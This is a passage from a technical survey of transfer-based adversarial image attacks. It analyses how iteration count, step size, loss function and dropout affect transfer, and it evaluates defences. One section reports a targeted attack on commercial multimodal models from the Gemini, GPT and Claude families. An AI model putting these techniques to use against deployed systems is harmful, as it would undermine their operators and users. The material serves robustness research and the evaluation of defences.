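| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |

Taking ten steps instead of one raised success on the surrogate by almost 28 percentage points but lowered it on all three targets. Dong and colleagues describe FGSM as underfitting the surrogate and I-FGSM as overfitting it. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised success on the targets above FGSM's, which soon overturned the conclusion that single-step attacks transfer best.

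With each of the four networks used in turn as the surrogate, one-step FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in ten of the twelve pairs of surrogate and target. Its average success rate was 28.6%, compared with 24.2% for I-FGSM. In both exceptions the target was Inception v3. I-FGSM fooled it 35.8% of the time from Inception v4 and 37.8% of the time from Inception-ResNet v2, while FGSM fooled it about 33% of the time from each. These architectures are related, so they may share more of what the later steps exploit. However, their similarity can't fully explain the exceptions, because FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4.

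The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues repeats the comparison with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a wider range of targets. FGSM succeeded more often than I-FGSM on all seven undefended targets. Its lead was between 14 and 19 percentage points on the three convolutional networks, including VGG-16, where FGSM succeeded 54.6% of the time and I-FGSM 36.5%. The lead was less than 5 points on the four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Neither attack reached 20% on any transformer, so there was less room for a gap.

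With several surrogates, the order reverses and I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM. Dong and colleagues attacked three networks at once, averaging their logits, and tested the images on the fourth. I-FGSM beat FGSM on every held-out network, with success rates of 72.1% versus 45.7% on Inception v3 and 43.5% versus 35.9% on ResNet-152. In the training analogy, the perturbation had three training examples instead of one, and fitting them more closely now improved transfer.

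### Whether the weaker iterative attack is faulty

An iterative attack that does worse than a one-step attack usually has something wrong with it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) made this a standard check. By that check, the figures above could mean that I-FGSM transfers badly only because researchers have run it badly.

The check makes sense when the attacker maximises the loss of the same model that provides the score. Both attacks search within the same budget, so the iterative attack could also produce the FGSM image. If it ends at a lower loss, the optimisation has failed, possibly because of a bug, a poor step size or misleading gradients. In a transfer test, the score comes from a different model, so optimising the surrogate's loss better does not guarantee a more successful attack. In *SoK*, a critical survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and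 colleagues (2023) likewise describe the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues as written for white-box settings.

The rule does apply on the surrogates themselves, and I-FGSM satisfies it easily. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 100% of the time, compared with 72.3% for FGSM. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for FGSM. The check is still worth running on the surrogate before interpreting a transfer result.

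Suya and colleagues think another of the guidelines, to run attacks until they converge, does apply to black-box attacks. In a transfer attack, however, the attacker can see convergence only on the surrogate, and cannot tell whether success on the target peaked earlier without querying it. Researchers who test every step on the target and report the best one can compare attacks fairly, but they overstate what an attacker who sends no queries would achieve.

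### Three ways to add iterations

Increasing the number of iterations T either makes each step smaller or increases the total movement, depending on how the step size α is set. An experiment can also enlarge the perturbation budget along with T. These setups can produce success curves of opposite shape.

The algorithm in the momentum paper sets the step size to α = ε/T, so increasing the number of iterations T divides the same total movement into smaller steps. Dong and colleagues varied T from 1 to 10 with Inception v3 as the surrogate. As T increased, I-FGSM's success on the other three undefended networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. At T = 1 the step size is 16 and I-FGSM is identical to FGSM, and at T = 10 the step size is 1.6. I-FGSM's curve for Inception v4 therefore runs from 28.2% to 22.8%, the figures in the table above.

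*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* treats infinitely many infinitesimal steps as the general form of a multi-step attack. Near that limit, plain gradient steps follow a continuous path, and doubling T only divides the same path into smaller steps. With α = ε/T, the success rate should therefore level off as T grows, even if the surrogate and the target are very different.

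With α fixed, each extra iteration optimises the adversarial example further. The table shows the effect in the two-number example from the previous section. It gives the target's loss after T steps of I-FGSM with a budget of 1, once with the step size tied to T and once with a fixed step size of 0.25.

| Iterations T | Target loss, α = 1/T | Target loss, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
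| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 0.00 |

The target's loss starts at its highest value and falls slowly towards 1.2 when the step size shrinks as T increases. With a fixed step size, the loss starts low, rises and then falls to zero, as before. The two columns agree only at T = 4, where the step sizes are equal. Both columns use the same models and update rule, so a statement such as "transfer falls with more iterations" means little without the rule for choosing the step size α.

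Dong and colleagues also ran the third kind of experiment, raising the budget from 1 to 40 with a step size of 1 so that the number of iterations grew in proportion. I-FGSM's success on ResNet-152 now increased steadily with T. FGSM's success also increased steadily, even though it always takes only one step, so the larger budget is the obvious explanation.

Tying α to T also usually makes I-FGSM's perturbation smaller than FGSM's, even though both attacks have the same limit. FGSM changes practically every pixel value by the full 16, while I-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6 does so only where the gradient never changes sign. A pixel value that goes up seven times and down three times ends just 6.4 from where it started. Smaller perturbations tend to transfer less well. Dong and colleagues point out that momentum keeps the direction steadier, which makes the perturbation larger in Euclidean norm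 and may account for part of momentum's advantage.

The fall from 28.2% to 22.8% may therefore result from both a closer fit to the surrogate and a smaller perturbation. Separating the two effects would require comparing perturbations of equal overall size, as in the interaction experiments, or running the iterative attack long enough to use its full budget.

### Long runs with a fixed step size

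Qin and colleagues did such runs, keeping α at 2 and ε at 16, so that a pixel can reach its limit in eight steps. They recorded untargeted success after 10, 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations. Each figure is an average over three random seeds on 1,000 images. The first two rows below show one pair, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target. The other two rows average all twelve pairs tested among ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3.

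| Success rate (%) after | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 34.7 | 34.6 |
| MI-FGSM, ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| I-FGSM, average of 12 pairs | 45.0 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| MI-FGSM, average of 12 pairs | 65.3 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 65.9 |

Between 10 and 100 iterations, I-FGSM's success rate rose by 8 to 17 points on all twelve surrogate-target pairs. After that it hardly changed. From the highest reading to the last, success fell by at most 2.0 points for I-FGSM and 3.3 points for MI-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, I-FGSM kept rising slightly and peaked at 400 iterations on all three targets. None of these drops resembles the collapse in the two-number example, although success does fall clearly on some defended models.

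These curves are consistent with the decline that Dong and colleagues saw, which occurs within the first ten iterations, as the steps shrink. The fixed-step curves rise later, probably in part because the perturbation is still filling its budget. A pixel needs eight steps of size 2 to reach its limit, so after ten steps, many pixels that have reversed direction a few times will still be short of it. MI-FGSM reverses less and fills the budget sooner, which would explain why its curve is flat from the start.

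Within the same budget, there are more transferable images than the ones I-FGSM finds at its plateau. MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 53.2% of the time after ten iterations, whereas I-FGSM was still below 35% after 400. Qin and colleagues' modification of I-FGSM, which searches for flat regions, was still improving late in the run, with its success on this pair rising from 48.3% at 100 iterations to 57.0% at 400.

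A plateau in the success rate is overfitting if the surrogate's loss keeps rising while the target's loss does not. The success rate can't show whether this is happening, because it measures only how often the target's label is wrong. It would stay the same if the target's loss fell considerably on images that the target still misclassifies, or if new successes on some images offset new failures on others. A level curve does rule out a large net loss of successful images.

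The readings are also sparse, with none between 10 and 100 iterations, so a peak in that range would not show up. In the interaction experiments, momentum's transfer did peak at an intermediate step of a 100-step run. The late changes are too small to interpret. For a success rate near 35% on 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is larger than I-FGSM's decline from 35.5% to 34.6%.

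These runs also don't show whether a long I-FGSM attack eventually overtakes FGSM, because Qin and colleagues did not include FGSM. Taking its figure from another paper would be unreliable, because results differ too much between papers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, Qin and colleagues report 68.2% for I-FGSM after ten steps, while the benchmark by Wang and colleagues reports 36.5% for the same budget and number of steps. The step sizes differ slightly, and Qin and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales the features inside the network. The benchmark's figure for FGSM is 54.6%, so I-FGSM would appear stronger than FGSM if one used Qin and colleagues' figure for I-FGSM, but weaker if one used the benchmark's.

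### Why targeted attacks gain from longer runs

Ten iterations are usually far too few for a targeted attack. Qin and colleagues credit *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) with discovering that ordinary iterative attacks reach fairly high targeted success if they run for many more iterations and use a suitable loss. These attacks outperformed more elaborate ones that manipulate a network's internal features.

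The table below shows the difference in success rates that Qin and colleagues measured with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. DI alone means I-FGSM with diverse inputs.

| Success rate (%) after | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, DI-TI-MI-FGSM | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Targeted, DI-TI-MI-FGSM | 16.3 | 66.9 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 74.9 |
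| Targeted, DI | 8.4 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| Targeted, I-FGSM | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

After ten iterations, the untargeted combined attack almost always succeeds, but the targeted version seldom does. After 400 iterations, the targeted version succeeds three times out of four.

The main reason is that a targeted attack has to change the surrogate's output more. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any of the 999 wrong labels overtakes the true one, and the label already in second place is often a similar class. A targeted attack must raise one particular label, which usually starts with a negligible probability, above all the others. Even after the surrogate gives the chosen label, further steps can strengthen the pattern that produces it, and a target model that needs a stronger pattern may then give the same label.

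Extra iterations help only if they keep adding something that the target shares with the surrogate. Plain I-FGSM gained nothing after 100 iterations and never exceeded 5.5% on this pair. With DI, each gradient comes from a different random version of the image, so a longer run draws on more versions, which may be why DI kept improving. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, however, targeted DI peaked at 33.1% after 200 iterations and fell to 30.2% after 400.

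The loss function also matters. In a targeted attack with cross-entropy, the attacker minimises −log p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the chosen label t. If z_k is the logit of label k, the gradient is

∇J = −(1 − p_t) · [ ∇z_t − Σ q_k ∇z_k ]

The sum runs over all the other labels, and q_k = p_k / (1 − p_t) is label k's share of the remaining probability. The factor 1 − p_t shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's probability for the chosen label approaches 1. This factor doesn't affect a plain sign step, but the step's direction still depends on which labels the surrogate ranks just behind the chosen one, and the target may rank different labels there. The logit loss, −z_t, removes this dependence because its gradient is −∇z_t, so every step raises the chosen label's score regardless of how the other labels rank. After 400 iterations on the same pair of models, DI-TI-MI-FGSM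 succeeded 74.9% of the time with the logit loss and 45.5% with cross-entropy.

Suya and colleagues question whether attacks should be compared by number of iterations. They argue that real attackers want the highest success rate within a given time. When they compared transfer attacks by running time, some could run more iterations and achieved higher success rates than they would have in the usual comparison.

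The amount of computation per iteration varies greatly between attacks. Plain I-FGSM computes one gradient per step, or 400 in a run of 400 steps. The flat-region attack of Qin and colleagues, in the version that starts searching for flat regions after 100 steps, computes eight more in each of the remaining 300 steps, for a total of 2,800. Comparing the two at 400 iterations therefore gives the flat-region attack seven times as much computation. The plateau suggests that extra time would help untargeted I-FGSM little, but an equal time limit could change the ranking for targeted attacks with DI, which were often still improving at 400 iterations.

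### A 2026 test on commercial models

The longest recent curve comes from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a targeted attack on six commercial multimodal models, two each from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. These models accept images as well as text, and they answer in free text instead of choosing from 1,000 labels. The attack therefore counted as successful if a separate language model judged that the attacked model's description of the perturbed image matched its description of the image the attacker wanted it to see.

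Using 100 image pairs per model and a fixed step size, they measured these average success rates:

| Iterations | 100 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success (%) | 69.5 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 84.5 |

Success rose on all six models between 100 and 300 iterations and fell on all six between 300 and 400. At 500 iterations, it was higher than at 300 on two models, the same on one and lower on three. Jia and colleagues conclude that going beyond 300 iterations does not consistently help, and use 300 as their default.

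The early gain of 16 points is much larger than sampling error. Each average covers 600 outcomes, so the standard error of the gain would be about 2.4 points if the outcomes were independent. They probably are not. The attack does not depend on which commercial model it targets, so all six may have received the same 100 perturbed images. In the worst case, the attack would succeed on exactly the same images for every model, leaving only 100 independent outcomes. The standard error would then be 5.8 points, and a 16-point gain would still be unlikely to occur by chance.

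The dip at 400 iterations is much less certain. The three-point drop is a net loss of 18 successes out of 600. If outcomes are independent, the standard error of this difference is 2.1 points, so the dip is only about 1.4 standard errors. The one-point drop between 300 and 500 iterations is half a standard error. All six models declined together, but this is less convincing than it looks, since a few weaker images among the 100 could have lowered every score at once.

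The dip could still be evidence of a decline if the same pairs appear at every iteration count, because the difficulty of individual pairs then largely cancels out of the comparison. Its significance would depend on how many outcomes changed. If 18 successes became failures and no failures became successes, the evidence of a decline would be clear. If 60 successes were lost and 42 gained, the net loss would be the same but could plausibly be due to chance. Assuming independent outcomes, a net loss of 18 is significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than about 84 outcomes changed in total. The averages alone don't show how many changed.

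The success rates on this curve may also be too high. At the default 300 iterations, the same attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models in the main experiment, which used 1,000 pairs per model. That is 10.5 points lower than on the 100 pairs in the iteration test. Even if each pair succeeded or failed on all six models together, the standard error for 100 pairs would be only about 4.3 points, so the smaller set was probably easier. Jia and colleagues also chose several of the attack's settings by their results on 100 pairs per model, which would favour those settings in the iteration test if it used the same pairs. Repeating the test on the 1,000 pairs and recording the outcome for each pair could show whether the decline after 300 iterations is real.

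## Why success on defended models can rise and then fall

### The 2021 experiment

In long untargeted runs against undefended models, success mostly levels off. Against defended models it can rise and then fall, as Xie and colleagues reported in 2021. They computed adversarial images on Inception v3 with DI-TI-MI-FGSM and a budget of 16, then tested them on three undefended models (Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) and three defended, ensemble-trained models (Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens). Each run used a fixed step size, one of ten evenly spaced from 1.6 to 16, and lasted 50 iterations, except that the runs with steps of 1.6 and 16 were extended to 200.

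On the undefended models, the success rate was on average 6.9 percentage points higher after 50 iterations than after 10, and large steps worked better than small ones. On the defended models, small steps worked better, and the success rate of DI-TI-MI-FGSM first rose with the number of iterations and then fell. Adding dropout largely removed this decline.

Xie and colleagues show these curves only in a figure and don't state in the text when success peaked or how far it then fell. For comparison, they report in a separate table that after ten steps of size 1.6, the attack fooled the undefended models 58.3% of the time on average and the defended ones 46.9%. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a rate near 47% is about 1.6 percentage points, so a small fall could be sampling error.

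### Whether different loss surfaces explain the fall

Xie and colleagues attribute both findings to how closely the surrogate's loss surface resembles the target's. An undefended target resembles the surrogate, so even a coarse search ends near a point where both losses are high. A defended target resembles it less, and only small steps find such a point. With more iterations, the attack moves past that point and overfits to the surrogate. This account is reasonable, but they did not test it directly, either by comparing the loss surfaces or by tracking the defended models' losses during the attack.

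A direct test would be fairly easy, because researchers have the weights of all six targets. At each iteration, they could compute the cosine of the angle between the attack's next step and the gradient of each target's loss. Demontis and colleagues used a similar cosine between two models' gradients, which can be compared across surrogates. For this attack, the step is a better choice than the surrogate's current gradient, because momentum, smoothing and the sign function make the two differ. If the explanation is right, the cosine should be lower for the defended models and turn negative around the peak in success, while staying at or above zero for the undefended ones.

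*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers and vision-language models, provides some indirect support. It reports stronger transfer from robust models to non-robust ones than in the other direction. Robust classifiers are sensitive to compact, meaningful regions of an image, whereas the sensitive regions of non-robust ones are broader and noisier. A perturbation computed on an ordinary network therefore uses part of its budget on regions where a robust target hardly responds. That would keep success low but would not make it fall, because changes to regions that do not affect the target leave its loss unchanged. Success falls only if later steps undo changes that were working.

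The theory has a similar gap. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a limit on how badly an attack can do against the target. The limit includes the attack's performance on the surrogates, the sharpness of their loss around the adversarial image, and a separate term for the difference between surrogate and target models. Better optimisation on the surrogates does not remove that last term. When it is large, the theorem guarantees little about the target, but it does not predict that success will decline.

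The step-size comparison is also hard to interpret, because step size affects the form of the perturbation as well as the fineness of the search. With steps of 16, a pixel value can only stay the same or change by 16 in either direction (apart from pixels close to 0 or 255), while steps of 1.6 allow 21 different values. Large steps do worse on defended models, and their coarser pattern might be the reason. The size of the perturbation does not explain the result, because large steps usually produce a larger perturbation, which ought to help against any target.

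### Saturation at the budget

Another possible cause is that the perturbation reaches its size limit. During the first ten steps of 1.6, some of the rise in success comes from the perturbation getting larger. After that, clipping removes whatever exceeds the limit. Xie and colleagues observed that the removed part eventually settles into a fixed shape, and they interpret this as a possible balance between the gradient steps and the clipping.

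Saturation explains why success stops rising, but it does not by itself explain a fall, because a perturbation that has stopped changing keeps the same success rate. For success to fall, the perturbation must still be changing within the budget in ways that make it less effective against the defended models.

The two-number example shows how saturation and overfitting can together produce the fall. The target's loss is a − b, and a reaches its limit of 1 at the fifth step. The last column below shows the target's loss if every perturbation is rescaled to Euclidean length 1, so that only its direction matters.

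| Step | Length of perturbation | Target loss | Target loss at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The product ab in the surrogate's loss makes the perturbation's direction worse from the first step onwards. For five steps, the perturbation's growing length more than makes up for this, and the target's loss rises. The budget then stops the growth, and the loss falls. Without a budget, the loss would keep rising towards 1.6 as the perturbation grew without limit.

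Changing the budget to see whether the peak moves would not settle what causes the fall. Doubling the budget in the example delays the peak from step 5 to step 9, even though the surrogate-specific term ab still turns the attack in the wrong direction. A better experiment would save the perturbation after every iteration, rescale all of them to one length and test them on the defended models. If the rescaled perturbations lose success well before the tenth step, the direction is deteriorating without clipping. If they lose success only after clipping begins, clipping is probably distorting the direction too. If they never lose success, the fall must be related to the size of the original perturbations.

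Results from the patch-wise attack, PI-FGSM, are weak evidence that clipping discards something useful. When a pixel's change exceeds the budget, this attack spreads the excess to the surrounding pixels. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on four ordinary networks at once and compared DI-TI-MI-FGSM with DI-TI-PI-FGSM, which uses the patch-wise method in place of momentum. After ten iterations, the patch-wise version's success rate was 7.8 to 10.4 percentage points higher on the three ensemble-trained models. But it also amplifies each step tenfold, so the gain may not come from redistributing the excess. The gain also seems at odds with the finding that small steps work better on these same models.

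### A second defended model and the problem of when to stop

Suya and colleagues found a similar peak with a different attack and different surrogates. They attacked an adversarially trained Inception v3 with SMIMI-FGSM, which combines ordinary momentum with gradient information from different regions of the image. They computed the perturbations on DenseNet-121, Inception v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 together. Success on the target peaked at around ten iterations, while the surrogates' loss kept rising until the end of the run.

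Success still rose and then fell when the attack used four surrogates at once, although attacking several models should reduce overfitting. All four were undefended, so a perturbation could fit what they had in common and still become less effective against an adversarially trained model. This is consistent with the idea that the difference between undefended and defended models matters, and that averaging over more undefended models does not remove it.

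The experiment used 100 images, so each success rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The step size was a tenth of the budget, so the peak also falls where pixels can first reach their limit. The experiment therefore cannot separate overfitting from saturation any better than the 2021 curves can.

It does show a practical problem for the attacker, who has to choose when to stop without querying the target. Success on the surrogates reaches 100% almost immediately, often long before success on the target peaks, so an attacker who stops at that point usually stops too soon. Waiting for the surrogates' loss to level off can mean stopping much too late. Suya and colleagues advise against using either signal and leave finding a better one to future work.

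An attacker could hold back one model for validation, much as ordinary training holds back data, but the choice of model is critical. In the 2021 experiment, 50 iterations beat 10 on undefended targets, while success on defended targets eventually fell, so an undefended validation model would have misled an attacker. The attacker would need a validation model with a similar defence, and so would need to know or guess what the defence is. An attacker who has such a model could also use it as a surrogate.

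### Smoothing the image before classification

The fall can occur even when surrogate and target share every weight. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) defended a ResNet-152 by smoothing its inputs, and sometimes its intermediate features, without retraining it. They tested simple averaging filters and methods that try to preserve edges, such as anisotropic diffusion, which smooths less where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. They attacked the model with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is similar to I-FGSM but usually starts from a random point within the budget.

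As the number of PGD iterations increased from 1 to 100, the smoothed classifier's accuracy first dropped and then recovered, so past some point more iterations made the attack weaker. Without smoothing, accuracy kept dropping and settled at a low level.

Tang and colleagues computed the perturbations on the bare ResNet-152 and applied the smoothing afterwards. Although they call this a white-box attack, the bare network was in effect the surrogate and the smoothed classifier was the target. The two differ only in the smoothing, so the recovery cannot come from a difference in architecture, training data or weights.

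They explain this geometrically, picturing the attack as a path away from the original image and smoothing as a different, approximate way back. The best amount of smoothing then depends on how far the attack has gone. An explanation based on overfitting is that later iterations may rely increasingly on fine patterns that the undefended network responds to but smoothing removes. Both explanations are plausible. One could test whether the attack relies increasingly on fine patterns by separating the perturbation at each iteration into coarse and fine parts and trying each part on the smoothed classifier.

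To save computation, Tang and colleagues switched from the full validation set to 5,000 images at iteration 50, which put a visible bump in the curves. Comparing iteration 20 with iteration 100 therefore mixes two sets of images, and only the trends within each side of the switch avoid this problem. The researchers had also tuned each filter against 20-iteration attacks. That should have favoured the defence near 20 iterations, so it does not easily explain why the defence would recover at much higher counts.

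The PGD images were also stored as JPEGs, and JPEG compression is itself a mild form of purification. Compression cannot account for the whole recovery, because the unsmoothed network also received compressed images and its accuracy stayed low. But it had already removed some of the fine detail before the filters were applied.

### How far the pattern reaches

The clearest rise and fall appears in attacks on models trained with ensemble adversarial training, a 2017 defence that is weak by later standards. The three models from the feature-denoising work are much harder to fool. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, DI-TI-PI-FGSM succeeded against them only 10.4% to 11.7% of the time. Rates this low have little room to fall, and Xie and colleagues' iteration curves don't include these models.

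The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is broader, but it uses only fixed iteration counts. The table shows untargeted success rates, in per cent, against the benchmark's five defences. The surrogate is ResNet-50, and the two iterative attacks run for ten steps.

| Defence | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.0 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
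| HGD | 8.8 | 5.9 | 17.9 |
| NRP | 53.1 | 42.3 | 58.5 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 8.7 | 13.3 |

The three attacks have nearly the same success rate on the adversarially trained model. The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM is three images out of 1,000. This model comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter's 2020 work on fast adversarial training and is not one of the ensemble-trained networks.

Its 40% is also probably less alarming than it looks. The figure includes any images that the model would have got wrong without a perturbation, and Wang and colleagues do not report that baseline. In their tables, no untargeted attack scores below 38.4% on this model, and nearly all the targeted ones score close to zero, which suggests that most of the 40% consists of mistakes the model would make without a perturbation. If so, these basic attacks cause very few additional errors, and their success rate would stay almost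 flat over iterations whether or not the perturbation was overfitting.

Some transfer attacks do work against the model. OPS, which averages over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, has a success rate of 60.9%, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking, reaches 70.8%. These rates are high enough that a drop would be visible, so attacks like these would be better candidates than I-FGSM for a test over many iterations.

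The attacks' success rates differ much more on the three defences that clean the image. I-FGSM does worse than FGSM on all three, by 10.8 points on NRP and 7.1 on DiffPure. On DiffPure, the iterative attack does worse than the single-step attack even with momentum. This fits the result with smoothing filters, which also remove fine noise before the image reaches the classifier. However, the table cannot show a rise and fall, because it includes only two iteration counts and FGSM's perturbation is usually larger.

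Success can also fall on undefended targets. *LGV* (2022) describes an attack that continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects many versions of its weights to attack. With these versions, success against ResNet targets peaked at around 50 iterations of I-FGSM, but success against the undefended Inception v1 and v3 was already falling by then. With the original surrogate, success against all the targets peaked at about 50 iterations. A defence may make the target different enough from the surrogate for success to fall early, but other differences between the models can apparently have the same effect.

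### What a single iteration count can hide

A transfer attack can become weaker as it runs longer, although researchers who test defences often assume that a longer attack is stronger. A defender who tests only at 200 iterations may be measuring the attack after its success has peaked, and would then report more robustness than the model shows against an attacker who stops earlier. In the smoothing experiment, testing only at 100 iterations would make the filters look better than they do at the low point of the curve, even though the filters and the network are the same.

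Testing only at ten iterations has the opposite risk, because a small-step attack may still be gaining strength, which again makes the defence look better than it is. The iteration count can also change which of two defences looks stronger if attack success peaks at 10 iterations on one model and at 50 on the other. A different step size could reverse the order again.

A defender should therefore test a range of iteration counts and step sizes and report the worst result. Even the worst result can understate the model's vulnerability, because different images may fool the model at different iteration counts. Suppose an attack fools the model on 50 of 100 images after 10 iterations and on 45 after 100, and that 15 of the 45 are new. The peak success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can submit both versions of each image would succeed on 65 images.

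The defender also has access to the target's own gradients, which the transfer attacker lacks. When extra iterations make an attack weaker, the first thing to check is which model supplied the gradients. For the smoothed ResNet-152, computing the gradients through both the smoothing and the network would give a real white-box test of the defence.

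## Why dropout weakens the fit to one model

### The expected loss over random masks

With dropout, the attacker no longer looks for the image with the highest loss on the intact surrogate. The goal is an image whose loss stays high, on average, when random parts of the computation are missing. If the attacker drops input values, the problem becomes

maximise E[ J(m ⊙ x_adv, y) ] subject to ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε

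The mask m has one entry for each of the image's 268,203 values. Each entry is 0 with probability γ and 1 otherwise, independently of the others. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and E[·] is the average over all masks. When γ = 0, this is the original problem.

There are 2^268,203 possible masks, too many to compute the average over them exactly. Xie and colleagues instead draw one new mask at each step and use the gradient of J(m ⊙ x_adv, y). This is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, so the noise averages out over many draws.

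The new objective can be seen as an attack on many models at once. Each mask turns the surrogate into a thinned model that ignores the dropped values, and the expected loss is the average over all these models. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) used dropout for this reason in a poisoning attack, where the attacker slips slightly altered images into a network's training data so that the trained network misclassifies one particular image. Adding surrogates improves transfer, but memory and time limit how many an attacker can use. Dropout provides some of the variety of a larger collection. However, the thinned models share the same weights, so they vary less than separately trained networks. If all of them respond to a pattern that the target ignores, averaging over masks will not remove it.

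The objective also requires the perturbation to work when parts of it are missing. Xie and colleagues describe dropout as a defence that the attack trains the perturbation to overcome. The requirement applies only on average, so a perturbation can fail under some masks if it works well enough under others.

Dropping a pixel is similar to the removal step in the interaction measure from the earlier section, except that it removes the photograph's content at that pixel as well as the perturbation.

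### Effects that need several components

Suppose that part of the surrogate's loss is a product of k components of the input. The product survives only if the mask keeps all k of them, which happens with probability (1 − γ)^k. If the kept components retain their original values, then

E[product after masking] = (1 − γ)^k · product

At γ = 0.5, dropout reduces the effect of a single component to 50%, a pair to 25% and a group of four to about 6%. At γ = 0.1, it reduces them to 90%, 81% and 66%.

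Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) proved this rule for dropout in network training in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*. They argue that the shrinkage offsets the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations. Twenty-five inputs form 300 pairs, 2,300 triples and 12,650 groups of four, so a flexible network has many more chances to fit an accidental combination than an accidental single effect. This is consistent with dropout's original purpose of keeping units from depending on particular other units.

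A version of the rule also holds for functions that contain no products. For a fixed image, any network's output equals a sum of terms, each of which counts only when a particular set of image parts is present. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) proved that averaging over random masks multiplies each term by (1 − γ) raised to the number of parts in its set.

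Multiplying every component by 1 − γ scales a product of k components by (1 − γ)^k, which is the same factor that dropout gives on average. The two methods can differ for other joint effects. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when two pixels both exceed 10 and 0 otherwise, and both pixels equal 30. Halving them gives 15, so the detector still outputs 1. Dropout at γ = 0.5 keeps both pixels under only a quarter of the masks, so the average output falls to 0.25.

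### The two-number example with dropout

The earlier example had a surrogate loss of a + ab − 0.6b and a target loss of a − b. The unperturbed input is (0, 0), so dropping a or b removes only the perturbation. With independent masks at γ = 0.5, the expected surrogate loss is

0.5a + 0.25ab − 0.3b

The gradient for b is now 0.25a − 0.3. Since a cannot exceed 1, this gradient is always negative, and the attack pushes b down to −1. The target's loss rises to its maximum of 2. The intact surrogate's loss ends at 0.6, compared with 1.4 without dropout, so the attack loses more than half of its white-box strength.

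A low dropout rate does not have this effect. For a general γ, the gradient for b is

(1 − γ) · [ (1 − γ)a − 0.6 ]

When a is at its limit of 1, the gradient is positive for any γ below 0.4. The table shows the target's loss when the attacker follows the exact gradient of the expected loss in steps of 0.25, as in the original example.

| Step | No dropout | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
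| 5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.51 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| 56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

At γ = 0.1, the target's loss still rises and then falls, but more slowly. At γ = 0.5, the loss no longer falls, but the attack needs 56 steps to reach its final point, compared with 17 without dropout. An attacker who stopped after five steps would have done better without dropout.

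If the target were identical to the surrogate, dropout would instead lower the target's final loss from 1.4 to 0.6, because dropout shrinks joint effects even when the target shares them.

Lengerich and colleagues found a similar trade-off in training. They added a 21st class to a collection of newsgroup posts in 20 classes. The new class was the correct label whenever k extra random features were all above 0.5, which made a k-way joint effect useful for the task. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. By analogy, the best rate for an attack should depend on how many joint effects the surrogate and the target have in common, which an attacker cannot measure without access to the target.

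### What changes when dropout rescales the kept values

Standard dropout divides each kept value by 1 − γ, so its average stays the same. A product of k different components survives with probability (1 − γ)^k and is then larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^k, so its average stays the same too. In the two-number example, the expected loss is therefore still a + ab − 0.6b at every dropout rate, and following its gradient leads to the same overfitted point.

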